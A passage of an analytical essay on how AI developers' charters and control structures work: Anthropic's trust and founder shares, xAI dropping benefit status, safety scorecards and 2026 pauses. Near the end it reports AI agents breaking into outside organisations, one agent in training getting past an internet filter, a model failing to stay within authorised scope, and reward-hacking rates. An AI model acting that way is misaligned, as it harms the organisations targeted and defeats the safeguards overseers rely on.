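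The seat Jay Kreps left is probably the seventh, since the trust's three other directors are in place. The new director must be acceptable to both the trustees and the committee. That person might be impartial, or might just have no record of upsetting either side.

The founders and the seventh director could together end Anthropic's PBC status if its charter requires no more than the statute. Under the statute, removing a PBC's public benefit takes a board proposal and a majority of the votes. The founders' 50.1% would supply the votes, and their three directors plus the seventh could make the proposal. The charter may set a higher bar, for instance by requiring the trustees' agreement.

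### A release the trustees want to stop

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that it expects to earn $3 billion in its first three months. The trustees study the safety tests and conclude that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The founders think the safeguards are good enough and want to release it next week.

The trustees cannot order a delay to the release. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus rules out any authority for them over daily management or strategy. They can advise and choose directors. They might not even receive formal notice of the release. According to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model is one action that requires advance notice, but selling access to a model that stays on Anthropic's own computers may not count as a transfer.

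They would have to persuade the board. Managers can release the model unless the directors stop them, which takes four votes when all seven seats are filled. If the three directors elected by the founders' votes want to release it and the three whom the trust alone elects want to stop it, the seventh director decides. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is three to three and the release goes ahead. The charter in force in early October let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept that rule, Dario Amodei would break the tie.

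The directors elected by the trust don't have to agree with the trustees. They owe the same balancing duty as the rest of the board, and one of them might read the test results and side with the founders. The trustees could then replace that director with somebody who shared their view, without anyone's consent. But if the seventh director sided with the founders, the trustees would need the nominating committee's approval to remove that director. If the committee refused, the trustees could count on three votes at most, and the company would release the model.

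If the seventh director agrees with the trustees, the board votes four to three to hold the model back. The Class F share does not help the founders, because shareholders do not vote on product releases and the founders' 50.1% does not apply to the trust's directors. The board could also dismiss a chief executive who ignored its decision. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees themselves cannot.

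The safe harbour would probably protect the directors whichever way they voted, even though each founder's shares were worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price.

The founders could fight the four directors by trying to overrule the trust or by threatening to resign and take the staff with them, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

### Who can overrule the trustees

According to loops, the certificate of incorporation, as Anthropic amended it in September, does not contain the investors' "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter described. The certificate allows the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trustees and supermajorities of several other classes consent. loops inferred that the kill switch must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, also appears to bind the trustees and might restrict whom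 they can elect.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, read the full prospectus and concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. The employees would presumably help overrule it with their Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters. According to Mowshowitz, the number of these votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how much Anthropic stock the employee has pledged to charity.

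If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees' final protection is the staff. The founders could not overcome the trustees alone, and employees who agreed with the trustees that a model was dangerous could refuse to help. The precedent at OpenAI is discouraging, since nearly all the employees there sided with the chief executive.

Tying votes to charitable pledges is a clever response to this problem. An employee who has promised most of their stock to charity has less to gain personally from a rising price, which weakens the pressure that the *Amoral Drift* chapter described. But the pledge doesn't remove the incentive entirely, because a donor who wants to fund malaria treatment can give more if a release succeeds. And because votes depend on the size of the pledge, early employees with large holdings will probably have far more say than recent hires, regardless of who knows more about the model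 in question.

Anthropic has said that the trust agreement allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Those stockholders are unlikely to act against trustees who failed to object to a reckless release, and no member of the public is known to have a right to enforce the trust.

The company has also planned for what happens if the Class T share disappears or passes to somebody with no commitment to the mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions let directors decide how to balance the public benefit against other interests, so a new holder could have considerable influence by choosing different directors.

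### When the founders leave

A founder can lose their place in the Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, or selling too many shares. The LLC can also remove a founder for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Straits Times says a founder's successor can count towards the three, so the share could last a long time. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time as the Class F share, according to Mowshowitz.

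At that point Class A shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group elected each year. Companies once favoured this arrangement because it slows a hostile bidder, who has to win more than one annual election. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trustees would still elect their directors and would no longer face a bloc of founders with half the votes. The override that Mowshowitz describes would presumably lapse too.

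The trust therefore becomes stronger as the founders leave. This makes sense if the founders are the best guardians of the mission and the worry is about their successors, but less sense if the most dangerous decisions will come in the next few years. Mowshowitz expects the founders' control to end well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates "the singularity", meaning runaway progress in AI. If so, the trustees would have their greatest power only after the decisions they were appointed for had been made.

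### Why Anthropic wanted both

In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times describes the LLC as insulating them from market forces, and Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, including long-term ones. Anthropic designed the trust, by contrast, to limit the trustees' exposure to the company's financial results, so that they could judge whether the directors were striking the balance properly.

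The founders' Class F share and the nominating committee's consent requirement protect the founders from the trustees as well as from the market. Limiting investors' power does not by itself explain the founders' share, because four seats with no conditions attached would have let the trustees elect a majority of the board, whatever Class A shareholders wanted. The Class F share gives the founders control over the other seats and over general shareholder votes, and the trust's fourth seat is subject to the nominating committee's consent.

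There are respectable reasons to want the founders to prevail over the trustees. The trustees are few and choose their own successors, and no public disagreement has yet tested their judgement. OpenAI's directors showed in 2023 how badly a small board can handle its one big decision. The founders also know far more about the technology than a former central banker can. But the founders' wealth comes from the company, and the trust exists to bring in people whose wealth doesn't depend on it. Even after giving away 80% of their stock, each founder would keep shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price. If the founders can usually prevail, Anthropic gets much less benefit from having disinterested trustees.

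Mowshowitz also complains that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees' backgrounds support this. Their expertise is in global health, national security, central banking and physics, and none of them made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic lists that field first among the kinds of expertise it wants. By contrast, OpenAI appointed a well-known safety researcher to its Foundation's board in September. The gap might matter less if the trustees had good technical staff or filled the fifth seat with a specialist. They don't need to run experiments themselves, but they do need to know when not to trust a reassuring test result.

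He also thinks Anthropic uses the prospectus to play down both the danger of its technology and the sacrifices it would make for safety. In his reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. Suleyman named recursive self-improvement in 2023 as one of two capabilities that should be treated as warning signs. A trustee might win an objection to a single release, but objecting to the plan would mean opposing what Anthropic regards as the condition of its survival, and trustees have no authority over strategy.

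The academics the AP interviewed were more concerned with how much the structure leaves to the company's judgement. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, said that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. Trustees who disagree with the directors "will have to go through the effort of removing directors", he said, "and they may not be able to remove a majority". They might be unable to do so because they need the nominating committee's consent.

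Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, is less worried about who has the votes than that people steeped in Silicon Valley's belief that their work is good for humanity may not ask the right questions about how to measure a public benefit. Adding independent directors would not help much if the trustees chose them from the same circles. She also expects competition, including from Chinese developers whose models answer more freely, to tempt American companies to reconsider their safeguards. She said "the real test" comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

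Anthropic's charter could have settled more in advance, as OpenAI's does for safety decisions. Anthropic says its directors have the ordinary balancing duty, so they may weigh the $3 billion in the example against the risk of a weapon. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell in October, but it is not known to have that power.

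### The listing

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier. Trading began the next day at $111.50, 34% higher, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed. It totalled 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion at $83 each, including all the extra shares that the banks managing the sale had an option to buy. The founders sold around 23.6 million of the shares, worth about $2 billion.

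A separate private sale raised $26 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or provide computing power. The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue.

The published accounts show no change to the control terms between October and the listing. Financial Express, describing the revised prospectus, and The Tech Portal, reporting on the first day of trading, both give the founders 50.1% of the general vote and the trust a majority of the board. The price and the number of shares did change. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) puts demand at nearly seven times the number of shares on offer,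 so Anthropic had no reason to offer investors more say. Investors accepted a public benefit purpose that might cost them money, but they also knew that the people interpreting it owned about $140 billion of the same stock.

Listing did give outsiders two advantages. It cut the stake shareholders need to sue over the balancing duty from about $22 billion to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. It also requires the company to disclose more, which Gadinis thinks could matter as much as anything in the share structure, because "a lot of people are going to be asking questions". The trustees might benefit too, since a resignation in protest would be much harder to ignore at a company whose shares trade every day.

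Anthropic doesn't need to please investors for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the money from the listing, so it could afford to lose the $3 billion in the example. But it has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic will owe most of this money whether or not it releases a model on time, so repeated long delays would quickly become expensive.

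Amazon and Google each owned a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Their Class N shares give them no votes, but each has influence as a supplier because it has agreed to provide about $110 billion of cloud computing.

Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders must wait up to a year. If the trustees tried to stop a major release in the spring of 2027, the employees whose votes might decide the outcome would be weeks away from being able to sell most of their shares.

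## xAI's dropped benefit status and the charters of newer developers

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a Nevada benefit corporation for at most 14 months, and more than a year passed before the press noticed that it had stopped being one. OpenAI needs its Foundation's approval to change its stated purpose, and Anthropic's founders would probably need the support of at least one director from outside their own group to drop Anthropic's. xAI had no such arrangement.

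### A purpose taken from the statute

Musk's lawyers formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal, lists it as a domestic for-profit corporation. It could still have been a benefit corporation from the start, because Nevada benefit corporations are for-profit corporations that have opted into an extra chapter of the law. The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation* (2023), the first press report of that status, followed a filing in late November 2023. The company may have held the status since March or adopted it in November.

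Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups 'Benefiting Humanity'* quotes the purpose stated in xAI's filing, to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* uses nearly the same words to define the "general public benefit" that every benefit corporation in the state must pursue, so xAI promised only what the law already required. The chapter also lets a company add a specific benefit, such as improving human health or advancing knowledge. Musk had warned about AI for years and could have added one about safety, but neither news report mentions a specific benefit.

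On paper, Nevada's form is stricter than Delaware's in several ways:

- The company must report on its public benefit every year and post the report on its website. It must assess itself against a standard that an independent organisation developed, and the board must admit any material failure.
- A single director can sue over a failure to pursue the benefit, as can a shareholder with 2% of any class of shares. The company's articles can extend this right to anyone else.
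- The articles can give a specific benefit priority over other interests. Without such a clause, directors must consider a list of interests but need not rank them.

A founder who worried about future managers could have used the second rule to let an outside safety group sue the company. That power would have been limited, because neither the company nor its directors can be made to pay damages for failing to create the benefit. Gizmodo took the law to mean that no outsider could hold xAI to its claims of benefiting society, which is right unless the company's articles of incorporation allow it. Customers and neighbours can still sue over ordinary harms.

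### Who had to agree and who found out

CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended its benefit status by May 2024. To end that status, a Nevada company needs approval from at least two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote. Delaware has required only a simple majority since 2020.

The division of xAI's shares at the time is not public. The Information had reported that investors in X, Musk's social network, would own 25% of xAI. Those investors could have blocked the change if they had a class of shares to themselves, but not if all the shares were in one class, because blocking it takes more than a third of a class. Assuming xAI followed the statute, either its investors agreed or Musk held enough of each class to decide alone.

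Investors had little financial reason to object, because the status obliged directors to consider interests that might compete with theirs. The benefit corporation chapter protects shareholders more when a company takes on a public purpose than when it gives one up. Shareholders who oppose becoming a benefit corporation can require the company to buy their shares at market value, but the chapter gives no such right to those who oppose leaving. Nobody who represented the public had a vote, and the chapter doesn't require a company to warn the public or the state's attorney general.

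The change was in state records, but the press relied on older reports. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI alongside Anthropic as a public benefit corporation on 5 May 2025, about a year after xAI dropped that status.

xAI's first annual benefit report would have been due at about the time it gave up its benefit status. Companies have 120 days after the end of their financial year to send the report, so a company on a calendar year had until the end of April 2024. No benefit report from xAI has come to light. The timing may be a coincidence, and there is no public explanation of why the company gave up the status.

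Defenders of public benefit corporations hope that embarrassment will deter owners from dropping that purpose, but xAI dropped its benefit status without a public reversal that could embarrass its owners. A company with listed shares would find it harder to do this quietly because it has to send shareholders public documents before a vote, though most AI developers are still private.

### What Musk was arguing at the time

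In May 2024 Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of putting profit ahead of humanity. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Drops Suit Accusing OpenAI of Marring Founding Mission* (2024), he said it had become a "de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft in breach of an agreement to remain a nonprofit. He withdrew the suit on 11 June without giving a reason, a day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He sued again later that year and lost that case in 2026.

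Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk agreed at the trial that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, and Musk said yes.

Musk's legal position was more consistent than this exchange suggests. He testified that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". Donors had given OpenAI money for a charitable purpose, whereas xAI's investors had bought shares in a business. But his answer to Savitt weakens any claim that xAI didn't need a public purpose. Musk thought the profit motive made AI less safe, and xAI gave up its legal duty to consider other interests while he was making that argument about a competitor.

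### From xAI to SpaceX

Since then, the company has been through two mergers, both with other businesses Musk controlled. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing.

xAI's need for money was one reason for the second merger. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt, little revenue and well-funded rivals. Regulators were also examining xAI because its chatbot had spread sexualised images.

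xAI dropped its benefit corporation status in 2024, so it needed only the ordinary approvals to merge. If it had kept the status, a merger that ended that status would have needed approval from two-thirds of every class of shares. Whether this made a practical difference depends on how much of each class Musk held.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Its *Restated Certificate of Formation* gives its purpose as "to engage in any lawful act or activity" open to a for-profit corporation, which is standard wording for an ordinary company. The *Certificate of Formation* that SpaceX filed when it moved to Texas in 2024 has the same clause, so acquiring an AI developer did not change the company's stated purpose.

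SpaceX could have chosen otherwise, because the Texas Business Organizations Code lets a for-profit corporation add social purposes to its certificate and require its directors to consider them. Musk could make this change almost alone, since, according to the prospectus, he was expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing and to elect a majority of the board.

The AI business itself seems to operate through a limited liability company. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which xAI LLC is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A limited liability company's internal agreement is usually private, so it could contain a purpose that outsiders have never seen. SpaceX, as the owner, could presumably remove that purpose.

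### Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

Two start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders made opposite choices about becoming public benefit corporations. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, set up Thinking Machines Lab as one. eWeek reports that the company began with about 30 researchers and engineers and wants to make AI systems more accessible, understandable and customisable. These are its advertised aims, and the press coverage doesn't quote the public benefit named in its charter.

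No one is known to control Thinking Machines, but Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025) discusses reports that Murati would be able to win every board vote. Nnamdi Okike, an investor, told the magazine that this "invalidates the core function of the board", because the other directors would have no real say in decisions such as when to sell the company.

If the reports are right, Murati alone does the balancing that a PBC's board is supposed to do together. This could protect the purpose for as long as she believes in it. In Delaware, for example, the board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so she could block any attempt to remove the public benefit. But nobody else on the board could stop her from neglecting it. Fortune expects investors to demand more conventional terms in later funding rounds if a company with this arrangement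 performs only moderately well. She would then be less able to protect the purpose when the company needed money.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. In September, Reuters reported that the company had a regular for-profit structure. The company said at its launch that its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure, since it planned to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything else.

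The founders of an ordinary corporation can pursue a plan like this for years if their investors accept it, and directors can usually argue that it will eventually benefit shareholders. The founders run into trouble if an investor objects and they have to defend the mission for its own sake. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, gives the example of the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Its founders wanted to keep it community-minded, so they adopted a poison pill against eBay, a minority shareholder. A poison pill makes it very expensive for a shareholder to increase their stake. In 2010 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the pill because the directors of a for-profit company could not use it to defend a purpose other than shareholder value.

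Safe Superintelligence has no public benefit in its charter, so its owners cannot remove one as xAI's did. Outsiders are also less likely to be misled about what the law requires of it. But if its founders sold control, its directors would have to seek the best price, at least if it is a Delaware company.

| Company | Legal form | Stated benefit | Controller | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
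| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation until about May 2024 | Positive impact on society and the environment, since dropped | None; Musk has most of the votes at its owner | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | Charter wording not reported | None known; Murati can reportedly outvote the board | No change of form reported |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary corporation | None | None known | No change of form reported |
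| Inflection AI | PBC | Human well-being and productivity | None known | Private, with about 60 staff |
| OpenAI Group | PBC | AGI that benefits all of humanity | OpenAI Foundation | Private; expected to list by early 2027 |
| Anthropic | PBC | Responsible development of advanced AI | Long-Term Benefit Trust, alongside the founders | Listed in November 2026 |

Every developer in the table with an outside controller is a PBC, but three of the five companies that are or were benefit companies never had a known controller. xAI is the only one of them known to have dropped its purpose. This fits the view that a company's purpose needs someone outside management to defend it, though Inflection has kept its purpose without such a person. With so few companies, the pattern may be due to chance.

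### Whether anyone could prove a breach

How much a company loses by dropping its public benefit purpose depends partly on whether anyone could have enforced it, and so partly on its wording. xAI's purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", while Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI, with humanity's long-term benefit as the aim.

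If xAI had still been a benefit corporation when its chatbot spread sexualised images, and a shareholder with 2% of a class had sued, the words "taken as a whole" would have been a serious obstacle. xAI could have pointed to the millions of people who used the chatbot for homework or programming and argued that its overall effect was still positive. The shareholder could have measured xAI against the independent standard, but Nevada requires one that covers a company's general treatment of staff, customers, communities and the environment, so a developer might score well on it and still release a dangerous model.

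Anthropic's wording would give a shareholder more grounds for a challenge in a similar case. "Responsible development" describes how the company should behave, so a critic can point to a single decision without adding up all the good and harm the company has done. If Anthropic released an image generator with no safeguards, a critic could compare that decision with the company's own safety policy or its rivals' practices. The purpose also limits the company to AI. Anthropic would plainly depart from it by switching to property development, a move that xAI's purpose would have allowed.

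A clear departure from the purpose doesn't guarantee that a lawsuit would succeed. Suppose Anthropic's safety staff report that a model failed a test for helping with biological weapons, and the board approves the release anyway. If the directors read the report, had no personal stake and gave a sensible reason, Delaware's safe harbour would protect them, even if the release was hard to call "responsible". If they never asked for the report, a shareholder could argue that they were uninformed, and the purpose would help to show what they should have asked about, but the shareholder would need the board's records to prove it. Nevada's rule that the board must say each year whether it failed would help somewhat, but it relies on directors to report their own failures.

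A founder could write a much more precise promise into the charter, such as releasing no model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A shareholder could check this by asking for one document. But the company could choose a lenient laboratory, and the promise would cover only the dangers its author had thought of. A clause written in 2023 about chatbots, for example, might not cover software agents that break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in 2026. OpenAI's conditions partly avoid this problem by giving a committee the power to halt a release, so no one has to predict the danger in advance.

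## Whether purpose-bound developers behave differently

A charter's wording matters only if it changes what the company does. Several developers now publish safety policies that outsiders can score, and in 2026 some of them gave up time or money over safety concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI are PBCs. Google, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary corporations, and xAI has been an ordinary corporation, or part of one, since 2024.

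If purpose-bound developers behave differently from others, the legal form could be the cause, because a charter may change what directors are willing to decide. The difference could also come from the founders, since cautious people may be more likely to choose the form and would have been cautious without it. There may also be little difference if accidents, regulators and rivals push every developer in the same direction.

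### Two scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve had done so when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared their frameworks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The median framework scored 18%. A framework that combined the best answer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

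The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including test results, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew and decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

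| Developer | Legal form | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance part of that score | Index grade, Future of Life Institute | Governance grade in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | 34% | 49% | C+ (2.66) | B |
| OpenAI | PBC since October 2025 | 33% | 35% | C (2.28) | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 20% | 12% | C (2.01) | C- |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 21% | 15% | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
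| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | 18% | 25% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Benefit corporation until about May 2024 | 16% | 16% | F (0.65) | F |

The PBCs lead on both scorecards, but by very different margins. OpenAI's framework scored 13 percentage points higher than Google DeepMind's, while the two companies have the same letter grade in the index.

Publishing a framework also does not guarantee that a developer will follow it. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced. OpenAI published its first framework in 2023, almost two years before it became a PBC, so becoming a PBC cannot be why it wrote one. However, a nonprofit with a public mission was running the company at the time.

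### Whether the governance marks are circular

Three of the four indicators in the index's governance domain concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns a company's structure and mandate. The criterion for the fourth is whether legally binding mechanisms constrain managers or shareholders, and the grading sheet gives PBC status as an example. The sheet describes Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation at length, but lists Google DeepMind and Meta each simply as a "for-profit company". An expert who followed the sheet would give a company a better mark for being a PBC, so the governance grades can't be evidence that PBCs behave better.

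The sheet also overstates the form's effect. Delaware's statute mostly permits directors to resist short-term financial pressure, but the sheet treats PBC status as a binding constraint that can override that pressure.

The circularity does not change the order of the overall ranking. Converting the published letter grades to numbers and leaving out the governance domain gives averages of about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. OpenAI, which has a nonprofit controller and a public purpose, scores almost the same as Google DeepMind, a division of an ordinary corporation.

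Stelling and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, because their governance criteria cover risk officers, audits and board oversight, which any company could adopt. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 38% on governance, higher than OpenAI, although SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The two scorecards are not fully independent, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators in its safety frameworks domain.

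Another way to address the problem is to test the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker in December 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an iAfrica article based on a TechCrunch report, gives the tracker's results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% and two of Anthropic's models had 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

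Flash is one of Google's smaller models, so size may explain part of that gap. Google's newest large models did best on a different test, which measured resistance to instructions that attackers hid in the material a model was reading. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so someone else should check Gray Swan's favorable results for OpenAI.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

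Under Anthropic's earlier safety policy, the company would stop training once a model reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the trigger, it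 promises public safety goals, a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and some commitments that apply only when it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

AI Coachella Valley (2026), a website summarising a report in Time, says Dario Amodei and the board approved the policy unanimously. If that is right, the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust voted for it. They seem to have been a minority of the board until April, too few to block the policy alone, but a unanimous vote suggests they did not want to. The trustees' own view is not public. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change because he thought specific commitments had been a mistake.

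Anthropic lost mainly credibility by removing the pledge, which might one day have been very expensive to keep. The company was under pressure from well-funded rivals and from the Pentagon, which had given it until 28 February to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose a contract. Its stock-market listing was nine months away. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the pledge had not been tested when the company dropped it.

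Anthropic's argument is based on a reasonable interpretation of its public benefit. Directors who believed that pausing alone would leave AI to less responsible developers could vote in good faith to drop the pledge. But an ordinary corporation could make the same argument, and Semafor notes that Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar concerns.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Two PBCs and two ordinary corporations retreated from similar pledges, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that the PBC form makes companies keep their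 promises.

The trust did affect what replaced the pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic may go ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose, but only if both the board and the trust approve. This is a narrow exception, since the trustees usually have no authority over releases. In April, Anthropic (2026) also let the trustees request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

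Google and Meta have no comparable body to give such powers to. But the trustees' new powers come from a company policy, which Anthropic revised seven times in less than three years.

### The Pentagon's terms

In the same month, Anthropic kept a different promise. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), the Defense Department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. xAI, by contrast, has committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints", according to the Future of Life Institute.

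This is the best evidence from 2026 that a purpose-bound developer will accept a loss, but it is weaker evidence that its legal form was the reason. Abiri points out that the limits were in Anthropic's contract with the department, and objects that such a question should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". An ordinary corporation's directors could also have refused, because staff and customers would leave a company that helped to spy on Americans. The refusal had little immediate effect on the military, which kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran in March because the model was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

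### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies stopped some of their work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. For several weeks it also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The commercial cost is hard to judge from outside, but it did not stop Anthropic from releasing two new models in September.

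OpenAI stopped more. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Then, on 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. (The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.)

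Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Holding back a new flagship model is probably the clearest commercial sacrifice any of these companies made for safety in 2026, but it was brief. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's new models on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, about seven weeks after the Reuters report.

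OpenAI had strong reasons to stop besides its charter. A senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and another escape might have hurt the company more than a late release. OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, so future shareholders would read about any new incident. The government had already intervened in releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and that an earlier directive had restricted access to two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities.

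The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ordered any of the pauses or the shelving, or whether Anthropic's trustees had any part in the August measures. This is weak evidence that they weren't involved, because Kolter testified that the committee has asked for delays before without the public knowing at the time.

### Meta's delay

Meta has no public benefit in its charter and no controller like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), he said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

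He was using the delay to support an argument, so confirmation from someone outside Meta would be useful. If his account is accurate, an ordinary corporation did roughly what OpenAI did a few weeks later, and shareholder primacy did not prevent it. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over deployment, so a decision like this depends on the people running the company.

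The comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI is still uneven, because those two paused after their own agents attacked real organisations. None of the three ordinary corporations is known to have had a comparable incident in 2026, and nobody can say how Google or Microsoft would have responded to one. Suleyman's promise that Microsoft would halt a system that might go rogue has not been publicly tested.

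### The form, the founders or outside pressure

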